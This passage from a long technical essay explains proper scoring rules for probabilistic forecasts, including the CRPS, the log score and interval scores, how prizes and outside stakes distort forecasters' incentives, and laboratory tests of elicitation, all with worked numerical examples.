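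Later authors usually credit the CRPS to Matheson and Winkler's 1976 article and cite the 2007 journal version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper for the score's properties. Matheson and Winkler mention in a footnote that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by a different approach. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) cites Brown's 1974 work for the definition.

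### Why honesty wins on average but not every time

The threshold version gives a short proof that honesty pays. Suppose the forecaster believes that revenue has a chance k of falling at or below some threshold, and reports h. Her expected Brier score there is

k(1 − h)² + (1 − k)h² = k(1 − k) + (h − k)².

She cannot change k(1 − k), and (h − k)² is zero only if she reports her true belief. *Distributional regression with reject option* (2025) splits the whole CRPS in the corresponding way, into an unavoidable part and the squared gap between the reported and true distributions, added up over the scale. Matheson and Winkler had already noticed this split and described one part as rewarding honesty and the other as rewarding expertise or sharpness.

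In the example, the unavoidable part is 0.56, the honest forecast's expected CRPS. Narrowing the distribution adds 0.10, for a total of 0.66, and replacing it with a point adds 0.23, for a total of 0.80. If the buyer paid 1,000 dollars minus 500 times the CRPS, the forecaster would expect about 718 dollars for the honest distribution, 668 for the narrow one and 601 for the point.

The linear contract fails this test. It paid the same amount to the first forecaster, the rival who was certain of 16.49, and the forecaster with a median of 5.4 and a log standard deviation of 1.5. If the first forecaster's beliefs are right, their expected CRPS values are 0.56, 0.90 and 0.68, respectively.

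But if revenue turns out to be exactly 10, the point forecast wins with a score of zero, while the narrow forecast scores 0.07 and the honest one 0.23. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that helps explain this. The CRPS is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two random draws from the forecast. The subtracted term rewards the forecaster for admitting uncertainty, and it is the same whatever the outcome.

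The honest forecast always receives a credit of 0.56, and the point receives none. If revenue is 10, random draws from the honest forecast miss by 0.80 on average, which exceeds the credit. If revenue is 30, the draws miss by 1.24 on average, only slightly more than the point's miss of 1.10, so the credit puts the honest forecast well ahead.

The point forecast beats the honest one when revenue is between about 7.7 and 13.0, which the forecaster gives a 21% chance. It then leads by at most 0.23, but otherwise it can trail by up to 0.56. A buyer who pays on a single question will therefore give more money to the worse forecaster about one time in five. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the chance that the point forecast is ahead in total is well below 1%.

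Small mistakes about the spread cost a forecaster very little. Reporting a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1 raises her expected CRPS by 0.006, which costs her about 3 dollars under the payment above. Reporting 1.22 costs her the same. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that, in general, two forecasts have the same expected CRPS whenever their squared gaps from the true distribution add up to the same total. To tell whether a forecaster is overconfident or underconfident, a buyer has to count how often her ranges contain the truth, because her average CRPS doesn't show it.

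All these comparisons concern averages, so they assume a risk-neutral forecaster. Kiefer proposes a version for people who dislike risk. The buyer asks for the 90% quantile and then draws a random threshold, say between 0 and 100 billion dollars. If the threshold is above the forecaster's report, she wins a fixed prize if revenue is at or below the threshold. Otherwise she gets a lottery ticket with a 90% chance of the same prize.

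If she reports 36 and the threshold is 50, she bets on revenue and believes she has a 95% chance of winning. If the threshold is 20, she gets the 90% ticket instead of a bet she thinks has a 76% chance of winning. Any other report would sometimes leave her with the worse of the two chances. Because the prize never changes, her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

### Comparing the CRPS with the log score

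The log score is the logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the value that occurred. It is also strictly proper, and Metaculus uses it. Higher log scores are better, unlike the CRPS, where lower is better. The following calculations compare the two on the log scale.

| Revenue ($bn) | CRPS, honest | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, point | Log score, honest | Log score, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
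| 10 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.10 | −1.5 | −6.4 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.13 | 2.30 | −3.6 | −29.2 |
| Expected | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 | −1.4 | −5.3 |

The narrow forecast beats the honest one for nearly the same outcomes under both scores, roughly from 6 to 16 billion dollars. The scores differ mainly in how much they penalize a miss. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecast never trails the honest one by more than 0.4, however high revenue goes. Under the log score, it trails by 4.9 when revenue is 30 billion dollars and by 25.6 when it is 100 billion. A point estimate has no log score column because it gives zero density to every value except one, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

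Gneiting and Raftery found the same contrast in real weather forecasts. They used 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each based on five runs of a weather model. They turned each set of runs into a bell curve whose standard deviation was the spread of the runs times a fixed factor, and looked for the factor that gave the best average score. The typical error was 1.55 times the raw spread, so the raw spread was too small. The average CRPS was best at a factor of 1.62, and the average log score at 2.41.

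They attribute the gap to occasions when the five runs nearly coincided, which made the forecast far too confident. The log score penalized those cases so heavily that widening every forecast improved the overall score. The 90% ranges contained the truth 90% of the time at a factor of 2.11, so the CRPS's factor left them somewhat too narrow and the log score's factor made them too wide.

Whether such severity is desirable depends on how much the buyer cares about rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.01%. Under the Brier score, from which the CRPS is built, this error adds about a hundredth as much to her expected loss as saying 40% when the chance is 50%. Under the log score, it adds nearly twice as much. A reinsurer might therefore want the log score, while a company setting next year's budget might find that the log score lets one freak outcome decide the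 whole contest.

The scores also treat near misses differently. Suppose revenue is 30 billion, and two forecasters each gave that value a 10% chance. One put the remaining 90% on 25 billion and the other put it on 3 billion. The log score is the same for both, because it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The CRPS, measured in billions, is 4.05 for the first and 21.87 for the second.

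Matheson and Winkler regarded this insensitivity to distance as a weakness of scores based on density. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo's opposing argument from 1979 that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. For a quantity like revenue, the case for counting distance is strong, since someone who planned for 25 billion would be much better prepared for 30 than someone who planned for 3. But the CRPS can also give good scores to people who rule out the true value. If revenue was 30, a rival who was certain of 29 would score 0.03 on the log scale, far better than the honest forecaster's 0.67.

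The log score has a practical problem when outcomes come in round numbers. In a forecasting challenge held in Southampton in 2005, it encouraged entrants to place artificially tall spikes of density on the exact values that could occur. A company that announces revenue "of 10 billion dollars" would give forecasters the same incentive. Gneiting and Raftery note that the problem goes away if the buyer scores cumulative probabilities, as the CRPS does, or asks only for probabilities of the values that can occur.

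Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The choice of rule would matter less if one forecaster were perfect, since every strictly proper rule would eventually rank her first. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, show that any decision problem produces a proper scoring rule, which suggests a way to think about the choice. The buyer acts on the forecast and pays the forecaster according to how well the action turns out.

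In their example, a traveller gains 4 from riding whatever the weather. She gains 10 from walking if it is clear and 2 if it snows, so she should walk unless the chance of snow is at least 75%. A forecaster who shares her gains has no reason to lie, but earns the same for saying 20% as for saying 70%. The CRPS avoids such ties by spreading the reward over every threshold. If some thresholds matter more to the buyer, she can give them more weight using Matheson and Winkler's method, and she can do the same with quantile levels if she cares mainly about the tails.

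A buyer who wants only an 80% range can use Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, a penalty equal to the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. This is ten times the sum of the quantile losses at 10% and 90%, so experts minimize their expected penalty by reporting their honest 10% and 90% quantiles. In the example, the expected penalty is 3.5 for the honest range and 5.5 for the narrow one.

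They also show why it isn't enough to check how often ranges contain the outcome and how wide they are. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts, three methods produced 95% ranges that each contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the smallest average width, 3.79, shrank its range to a single point when uncertainty was greatest. The range based on the true quantiles was wider, averaging 4.00, but had a lower average penalty under the interval score, 9.55 compared with 10.64.

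### Why paying for density fails

A payment proportional to the reported density at the outcome, without the logarithm, rewards a forecaster for putting all her probability on the mode, as in the earlier example of bands one billion wide. Her expected payment is proportional to the average of her true density, weighted by the probabilities she reports, and that average is highest when all the weight is where her true density peaks.

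On the log scale, where the mode is 10, the honest distribution earns an average of 0.28 and the narrow one 0.38. Narrowing the forecast further brings the average payment close to 0.40. Gneiting and Raftery give a counterexample that needs no extreme report. If the forecaster claims that revenue is certain to be between 5 and 20, with the density spread evenly on the log scale, she earns an average of 0.37, even though she thinks there is a 49% chance that revenue will fall outside that range.

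This payment did equally badly on the sea-level pressure data. It was highest when the standard deviation was only 0.05 times the spread of the five runs, which is nearly a point estimate, even though the raw spread was already too small. Meteorologists had judged real forecasts by a related score, which pays for the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome. That score was best at a factor of 0.02.

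The quadratic score for densities fixes the payment by penalizing narrow forecasts. It pays twice the density at the outcome minus the integral of the squared density, and that integral increases as the forecast gets narrower. The honest distribution still earns 0.28 on average, but the narrow one now earns −0.18. Other plausible formulas also encourage forecasters to report a single point. One adds the squared error of the reported mean to the reported variance and treats the total as a penalty, so a forecaster can reduce the penalty by claiming zero variance.

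### The choice of scale

A quantile refers to the same revenue whether the buyer works in billions or in logarithms. The 90% quantile of revenue is 36 billion, and the 90% quantile of log revenue is the logarithm of 36 billion. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a buyer can measure errors on any increasing transformation of the scale, and the same quantile will still be the forecaster's best report. The mode, however, changes with the scale. It is 3.7 billion if the forecaster bets on bands one billion wide and 10 billion if she bets on bands of equal width on the log scale.

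The scale does change which errors bring the largest penalties. For a point forecast of 10, the penalty for an outcome of 100 is ten times the penalty for an outcome of 1 when errors are in billions, but the two penalties are equal on the log scale. Under the forecaster's beliefs, the highest 10% of outcomes account for about 48% of the point forecast's expected penalty in billions and 22% on the log scale. The honest distribution still has the lowest expected CRPS in billions, at 8.6, compared with 9.9 for the narrow distribution and 11.3 for the point forecast.

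When all the forecasters are wrong in some way, though, the choice of scale can decide who wins. Suppose one says 20 and another says 4.5, each with complete certainty. On the log scale, the first has the lower expected penalty, 0.98 against 1.04, but in billions she has the higher one, 14.2 against 12.7. Under the log score, a change of scale adds the same amount to everyone's score, so the differences between forecasters stay the same.

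Scores from different questions are also hard to combine, because a CRPS in billions of dollars cannot sensibly be added to one in percentage points. A common remedy is to compare each forecaster's average score with that of a simple reference forecast, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper even when the original score is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for yes/no forecasts under the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

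### What no single score can elicit

A buyer who wants one number for the uncertainty instead of a whole distribution cannot use the variance, as the earlier example of revenue of 5 or 15 billion showed. The same problem rules out other single-number summaries of uncertainty.

A single score can elicit a summary of a belief only if mixing two beliefs with the same value of that summary always gives a belief with that value too. This is because the expected score under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected scores under the two beliefs, so an answer that is best under both is also best under the mixture. Quantiles of a continuous quantity meet this requirement. For example, if two people's forecasts both have a median of 10 and a third person thinks each forecast is equally likely to be right, her median is also 10.

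The width of an 80% range does not meet this condition. The width is close to zero for anyone nearly certain of 5 or nearly certain of 15, but about 10 for someone torn between the two values. So no score can give a forecaster who reports only the width an incentive to report it honestly. The buyer can still get the width by paying for the two endpoints with quantile losses and subtracting one from the other. The buyer can also get the variance indirectly, by paying for the whole distribution with the CRPS and calculating the variance from it.

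## Prizes, outside interests and influence over the outcome

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honesty is a forecaster's best strategy only if she cares solely about her expected score. In practice, the score often decides who wins a prize or a title, and the forecaster may own shares in the company whose revenue she is predicting. Some of these added incentives remove her reason to be honest, while others leave it intact.

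### Prizes for the top score

Suppose two forecasters hold the beliefs of the earlier example, with a median of 10 billion dollars and a log standard deviation of 1. The buyer gives 1,000 dollars to whoever has the better CRPS on the log scale and splits the prize if they tie. If both report honestly, they tie and get 500 dollars each. If one narrows her reported standard deviation to 0.9, she wins whenever revenue lands between about 4.5 and 22 billion dollars. She gives that a 57% chance, so her expected winnings rise to 570 dollars. Under the earlier payment of 1,000 dollars minus 500 times the CRPS, the same change would lower her expected payment by a little under a dollar.

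The rival can then respond with an even narrower forecast. If both keep their medians at 10, narrowing stops helping either of them once their stated standard deviations fall to about 0.81. At that point, they believe their stated 80% ranges have only a 70% chance of containing the outcome.

The temptation is stronger when more forecasters compete. If ten forecasters hold these beliefs and all report honestly, each has a 10% chance of the prize. If one of them narrows to 0.9 while the other nine stay honest, that forecaster wins 57% of the time. Even a point estimate of 10 wins 21% of the time against nine honest forecasters.

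For yes/no events, forecasters distort their reports by exaggerating probabilities. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks she has an 80% chance. Witkowski and colleagues credit Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) with the first thorough analysis of this game. In that model, two forecasters care about a mix of their own proper score and a bonus for beating the other, and they typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

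Contests for the closest point estimate of a continuous quantity reward a different tactic. Suppose three forecasters know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. But Witkowski and colleagues note that a forecaster who moves to just below 0.5 wins almost half the time, since she is closest whenever the outcome is lower. An extreme report of 0 would win only a quarter of the time. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, call the move to just below 0.5 "outflanking". They also point out that even if everyone is honest, the closest forecast probably belongs to one of the less precise experts when expert opinion clusters tightly and the outcome lands far away.

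Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs an annual competition to predict college basketball results. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

Organisers still have reason to offer a single large prize, because it attracts attention, as Netflix's million-dollar contest for predicting film ratings did, and is cheaper to administer than many small payments. They cannot fix the problem by changing the formula for choosing the winner. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, without randomness, no such formula can always make honesty strictly the best choice. A contest has finitely many possible winners, while each forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

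### Does a longer contest restore honesty?

A common reply is that luck averages out over many questions, so honesty is the best strategy in a long contest. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found some support for this in simulations of contests on continuous quantities. They simulated one player who knew each question's true distribution competing against 30 weaker players on five questions, under the scoring rule Metaculus used at the time. Honest reports put her in the top three 13.5% of the time. She could raise that to 17.3% by altering the standard deviation she reported on two of the questions. With about ten questions, distorting her report on a single one gained her much less.

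In their simulation of ten yes/no questions, however, skilled players who answered honestly reached the top five less often than any other group. Skilled players who took the question closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100% were the most successful.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a very long contest can reward forecasters for understating their confidence. In its model, one forecaster knows the true chance of every event, and the others know nothing and believe every event has a 50% chance. Suppose the true chances are all 90% or 10%. Under the quadratic score, the informed forecaster loses to a rival who always says 50% if the less likely outcome occurs in more than 30% of the events. If she says 70% instead of 90%, and 30% instead of 10%, she loses only if it occurs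 in more than 40%. Over 12 events, this reduces her chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.4%.

The gain is small and shrinks as events are added, but a contestant who wants only to win has no reason to forgo it. Monroe and colleagues prove that, with these chances and at least 32 events, the hedged report gives her a better chance of winning than any report close to the truth, provided her rivals are roughly honest. The buyer would then get forecasts of 70% from someone who knows the probability is 90%.

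They also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks she has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about her opponent's report and the outcomes. Adding questions can undermine this honesty, because it separates good forecasters from bad ones until the result is hardly in doubt. A contest with a moderate number of questions and evenly matched forecasters is therefore safer than a very long one with a clear favourite.

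### Lotteries and wagers

A lottery can restore honesty if each forecaster's chance of winning behaves like a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues build one called the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters and a proper score R that always lies between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average score of the others).

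These probabilities always add up to one. The forecaster's own report affects only Rᵢ, so she has the best chance of winning when her expected score is highest. As with Kiefer's fixed prize, her attitude to risk does not matter.

When the forecasters in the example who believed 80% and 90% both report honestly, the quadratic score gives the first a 50.5% chance of the prize by her own beliefs. Claiming certainty would reduce her chance to 48.5%. The lottery's drawback is that even if her 80% is exactly right, she beats her rival only 50.5% of the time. With 100 entrants, no one can have more than a 2% chance of winning, however good her forecasts. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no other contest that rewards honest reporting can do better under mild conditions.

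For contests with many events, they propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This method guarantees honest forecasts only if the forecasters also treat the events as unrelated. They would not do so for the revenues of several companies in one industry, since news about one company changes expectations for the others.

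Both lotteries also work for continuous quantities if the score has an upper and a lower limit. Witkowski and colleagues consider it cumbersome to ask for a whole distribution, so they use the quadratic score for the mean and the absolute error for the median, each rescaled to a fixed range. The formula would also work for a whole distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CRPS never exceeds 1, so a buyer could use one minus the CRPS as the score. The log score would not work because it has no lower limit.

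Lotteries need many more questions than ordinary contests to find the best forecaster. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, Frongillo and co-authors showed in 2021 that with n forecasters, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to log n in an ordinary contest with honest entrants, but to n log n in a lottery. Going from 10 entrants to 1,000 triples the number for the ordinary contest and multiplies it by 300 for the lottery. Frongillo's group also designed a method that adds random noise to the choice of winner. The number of questions it needs grows in proportion to log n, but forecasters report only approximately what they believe. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues knew in 2025, no important contest had used either the lottery or the noise method.

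Their own proposal, WOMAC, avoids randomness by comparing each forecaster with her most accurate peers instead of with the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% scores badly against the outcome but well against a peer average of 4%. They tested the idea on two sets of past forecasts, one of which had 1,683 people answering 50 questions. In both, a forecaster's WOMAC score predicted her accuracy on other questions better than her ordinary score did. Their case that WOMAC encourages honesty is less complete, because they prove that honest reports form an equilibrium, under certain assumptions, if the organiser can score forecasters against the true probabilities, which the peer average only estimates.

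Wagering mechanisms replace the single prize with payments between forecasters. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's 2004 rule, each forecaster receives her own proper score minus the average score of the others. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their quadratic scores, in dollars, are 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99, so the first pays 20 cents, the second receives 4 and the third receives 16. The organiser pays nothing, but anyone who expects to be less accurate than the others has a reason not to take part.

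Some of the more elaborate wagering rules reward honesty only if forecasters learn nothing from each other's opinions. Suppose a rule multiplies my score by the probability that another forecaster gave the event. If I treat her number as fixed, I should still be honest. But if I think she is well informed, I expect her number to be higher when the event happens, so my score will count more in those cases and I gain by overstating the event's probability. Witkowski and colleagues show that a published family of wagering rules has this flaw.

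### Rules that went wrong on forecasting platforms

Forecasting sites let people revise their answers while a question is open, so they need a way to combine scores over time. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites running Cultivate Labs software averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores up to the day the question was settled. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this average is not proper when an event can end the question early.

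In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks. If it does not, the question stays open for a year and then resolves as "no". A forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks make up her whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2 weeks out of 52. Her expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is smallest when p is about 74%, although she believes 10%.

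The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and cannot happen later, a forecaster scores best on average by reporting about 88% on the first day. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they appear to have entered 1 instead of 1% in their formula.) Dividing by the question's planned length fixes this, because two weeks then always count for 2/52 of the score. Metaculus already did this, and new users often complained about earning few points on questions that ended early.

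It is hard to tell how much the flaw affected real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen show suspiciously high early forecasts on one question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, but they doubt that anyone was exploiting the rule on purpose. The company behind Good Judgment Open told them it had known of the problem since a US government forecasting tournament, in which the other participants voted against correcting it. Its in-house platform for professional forecasters used a proper rule.

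Other problems arose even where the score for each question was proper. A forecaster judged by her average Brier score can improve it by skipping uncertain questions. If her average is 0.09, answering a question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90% will, on average, make it worse, even if she knows that probability exactly. On sites that add up points, people can climb the rankings by copying the crowd's forecast on as many questions as possible. Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving anyone who skips a question the crowd's forecast by default, which removes both incentives.

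Ranking people against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know. Eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered, and one of the ten said they had commented less over time because sharing did not help them. The organisers of a 50,000-dollar tournament on AI progress began to require comments after a first round with few of them. Paying each person partly for the accuracy of the group's forecast would encourage sharing, but the organiser then couldn't fix the total budget in advance. If the organiser used these payments only to work out each person's share of a fixed sum, helping others would again cost the helper money.

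### A stake in the outcome or in a decision

A financial interest in the outcome need not give a forecaster a reason to misreport her beliefs. Suppose she owns shares that gain 100 dollars for each billion of revenue, and the buyer pays her 1,000 dollars minus 500 times the CRPS. By her own beliefs, the shares are worth 1,649 dollars on average whatever she reports. She therefore still expects to earn 50 dollars more by reporting honestly than by narrowing her standard deviation to 0.3, and 117 dollars more than by giving a point estimate, just as she would without the shares.

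If a forecaster holds a stake worth k times the outcome y and receives a score S(r, y) for the report r, her expected total is her expected score plus k times her mean for y. The second term doesn't depend on r, so the stake doesn't change which report is best for her. This assumes she is risk-neutral, since a risk-averse shareholder would lower her forecast to earn more from the score when her shares do badly. It also assumes that she can't affect the stake's value, through her report or otherwise.

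An expert's forecast can affect her outside financial interests when someone acts on it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

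For example, suppose the mayor moves indoors if the forecast is 40% or more, the kickback is 20 dollars, and the mayor pays the forecaster 100 dollars times the quadratic score. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, she earns an average of 79 dollars by saying so. If she says 40% instead, she earns an average of 78 dollars from the score plus the 20-dollar kickback. Even if she were certain it would stay dry, saying 40% would cost her only 16 dollars, which is less than the kickback.

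Boutilier's solution is to subtract the forecaster's benefit from her pay. The mayor deducts 20 dollars whenever she rents the hall, so a report of 40% earns 78 dollars in total and an honest report earns 79. He proves that a payment rule makes honesty optimal in this setting only if it is a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision her report leads to. The mayor can keep her 40% threshold secret, because she only has to announce the score and promise to deduct the forecaster's benefit from whatever she decides.

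However, the mayor must know the size of the kickback. If she deducts 15 dollars and the true figure is 20, the forecaster still gains 5 dollars by changing the decision. The forecaster then benefits from lying if her true belief is between about 18% and 40%. If the mayor multiplied the score by ten, the range would shrink to between 33% and 40%. Boutilier derives general limits of this kind and notes that the remaining lies do little damage, because they occur near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall.

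The expert must also want to take part. If she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she may prefer to say nothing and keep the kickback. The mayor might have to pay her as much as she would gain from her favourite decision, so Boutilier advises decision-makers to look for experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to their own.

### Influence over the outcome

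Linear contracts can also give an expert who can affect revenue a reason to change it. Someone who holds these contracts gains one dollar per contract for each extra billion in revenue, whatever she paid for them. The forecaster who bought 9 contracts in the earlier example would gain only 9 dollars, which is too little to matter. But an executive with 10 million contracts would gain 10 million dollars, and could profitably spend almost that much to raise revenue by a billion. An executive who had sold the contracts would gain by driving revenue down.

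A payment for accuracy can instead reward the forecaster for holding revenue down. Suppose the buyer pays a fixed fee minus the squared error, the forecaster has reported 16.49, and revenue is heading for 20. She would gain about 6 dollars by holding it down to 19, whereas with the 9 contracts she would lose 9 dollars. As shown earlier, both payments reward the same report, but they differ by a term that depends on revenue, so they give different incentives to an expert who can influence it.

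An expert with full control over the outcome could earn a perfect accuracy score by naming any figure with certainty and then making it come true, so she would choose the figure that was easiest to hit. The scoring rule does limit what she can gain by interfering. Under the payment of 1,000 dollars minus 500 times the CRPS, our forecaster expects 718 dollars without interfering, so steering revenue can add at most 282 dollars. The gain from linear contracts has no such limit unless the buyer restricts how many one person can hold.

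Which incentive is worse depends on what the buyer wants. A company might welcome employees who try to raise its revenue but worry about those who hold it down to match a forecast. A buyer who only wants to know what will happen would object to both, and has good reason to exclude anyone who can influence the result.

### Paying for research

Honest reports are of little use if the expert has done no research. Suppose she starts from a 50% chance that a project will succeed, and research would move her to either 30% or 70%. If she is paid 100 dollars times the quadratic score, she expects 75 dollars without the research and 79 with it. If the research costs her 5 dollars, she will skip it and honestly report 50%.

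Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, credit Li and colleagues (2025) with finding the rule that most strongly encourages a risk-neutral expert to do a given piece of research when every payment must stay within fixed limits. In this example, that rule pays the expert 100 dollars if she puts the chance of success above 50% and success follows, or below 50% and it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. She expects 50 dollars without research and 70 with it, so she would pay up to 20 dollars to do it. But she earns the same for saying 51% as for saying 99%, so the rule no longer gives her a reason to report the exact probability.

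The best scoring rule also depends on what the buyer knows about the research. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and log scores are each optimal in different circumstances.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* studies experts who can choose how much research to do. In its model, an expert predicts the next toss of a coin whose bias could be anything between 0 and 1, and she can first toss the coin as often as she likes at a cost of c per toss. When c is small, the number of tosses she makes is proportional to 1/√c, and her typical error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of tosses. The error is therefore proportional to the fourth root of c. Multiplying all the payments by 16 has the same effect as dividing c by 16, so it only halves the error.

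The thesis derives an index for comparing rules that cost the buyer the same. For the average size of the error, the index is the integral of

[x(1 − x) / G″(x)]^(1/4)

over all probabilities x from 0 to 1, where G(x) is the expected score of an honest expert who believes x, and G″ measures how sharply that curve bends. A lower index means a smaller error. If the buyer cares about the average error, a rule that pays −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability given to what happened, is close to the best possible. This rule punishes confident mistakes even more harshly than the log score. Working out the index for the familiar rules gives an average error about 2% larger for the log score and 9% larger for the quadratic score. These gaps look small, but because errors fall so slowly with payment, a buyer using the quadratic score would have to pay about 43% more to close the gap.

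The ranking changes if the buyer mainly wants to avoid large errors. The log score is close to the best when she averages the fourth power of the error, and the quadratic score is close to the best when she averages the sixteenth power.

These results concern yes/no events. For a continuous quantity, Liu and Saona cite a 2026 paper by Wu in which the expert chooses how precise her information will be and the buyer wants it as precise as possible. The best payment rule in that setting pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the outcome and nothing otherwise. This rule can motivate research, but it gives the expert no reason to reveal how uncertain she still is.

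## Laboratory tests of how people respond to these payoffs

A payment that rewards honesty in theory can fail in practice because people dislike risk, misunderstand the rule or ignore it. Experimenters can detect such failures by telling participants the odds, for example that a computer has an 80% chance of choosing a red urn. If a participant then reports 70%, the experimenter knows the participant has misreported. Experimenters can't run this check on a revenue forecast, because nobody knows the true odds.

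### How risk aversion changes a report

Suppose the meteorologist believes the chance of rain is 80%, and the buyer pays her 100 dollars times the quadratic score. If she reports 80%, she gets 96 dollars if it rains and 36 if it stays dry, or 84 on average. Now suppose she values money by its square root, so she values a guaranteed 25 dollars as much as a 50% chance of 100. Her best report is then about 74%, which pays 93 dollars if it rains and 46 if it stays dry. She gives up about 40 cents on average to get more if it stays dry.

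In general, if she believes p, her best report q satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(payment if it rains)/u′(payment if it stays dry),

where u′ is the value to her of one more dollar. A risk-averse person values an extra dollar less when she already has more, so the last ratio is below one whenever she thinks rain is likely. Here it is 0.70, and her reported odds shrink from 4 to 1 to 2.8 to 1.

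Risk aversion can also distort reports under proper scores for quantiles, as Kiefer notes. Suppose the buyer asks the revenue forecaster for her 90% quantile and deducts 1,000 dollars times the quantile loss on the log scale. If she values a coin flip for 1,000 dollars at 380 dollars, however rich she is, her best report is about 42 billion dollars instead of 36 billion, because the higher number protects her from a large deduction if revenue is very high. If the buyer separately asks for her 10% quantile on the same terms, she would report 2.4 billion dollars instead of 2.8 billion. The buyer would treat 2.4 to 42 billion dollars as an 80% range, but she thinks it has an 85% chance of containing the outcome.

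Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, found the same widening in simulations with three quantiles, where the median moved only when the distribution was lopsided. They also report that Harrison and co-authors (2017) found milder distortions when people spread probability over intervals of a continuous quantity than when they judged a single event.

A likely reason is that the payments vary less. With the quadratic score for intervals, scaled to a maximum of 100 dollars, the payments for any two intervals differ by 100 dollars times the difference between their reported probabilities. The meteorologist's payment differs by 60 dollars depending on whether it rains. If a forecaster gives no interval more than 20%, her payment varies by at most 20 dollars depending on which interval contains the outcome, so she has less risk to insure against.

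### Paying with a chance of a prize

A binarized scoring rule pays the score as a chance of winning a fixed prize. The meteorologist would get a 96% chance of winning, say, 8 dollars if it rains and a 36% chance if it stays dry. The buyer draws a random number and pays the prize if the meteorologist's score is higher. An honest report gives her an 84% chance overall, and any other report gives her less. As with Kiefer's fixed prize, her attitude to risk should not affect her report.

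Eyting and Schmidt trace the idea to a 1961 paper by Smith. Hossain and Okui (2013) showed how to turn any proper score with upper and lower limits into such a lottery, and Schlag and van der Weele (2013) worked out a version for quantiles.

The method replaces the assumption of risk neutrality with the assumption that the meteorologist can combine her own uncertainty about rain with the stated odds of the lottery, by working out or sensing that 80% of 96 plus 20% of 36 is 84. Healy (2026) describes the general evidence on whether people combine chances this way as "pretty negative" in the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*. Scoring rules have been an exception, and Hossain and Okui found that the binarized quadratic rule outperformed the ordinary quadratic rule.

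A price list avoids the calculation by laying out Kiefer's random threshold for the 90% quantile as a list of choices, with one row for each threshold. On each row, the forecaster chooses between the bet on revenue and the 90% lottery ticket, and she would switch from one to the other at 36 billion. The buyer then picks one row at random and pays according to her choice on that row.

### Does explaining the incentives help?

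If a payment rule encourages honesty, people who understand it better should be more honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with groups of about 60 students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, participants learned the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that the computer would choose a red urn instead of a blue one. They then reported that chance under a binarized quadratic rule with an $8 prize. All of them read that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning.

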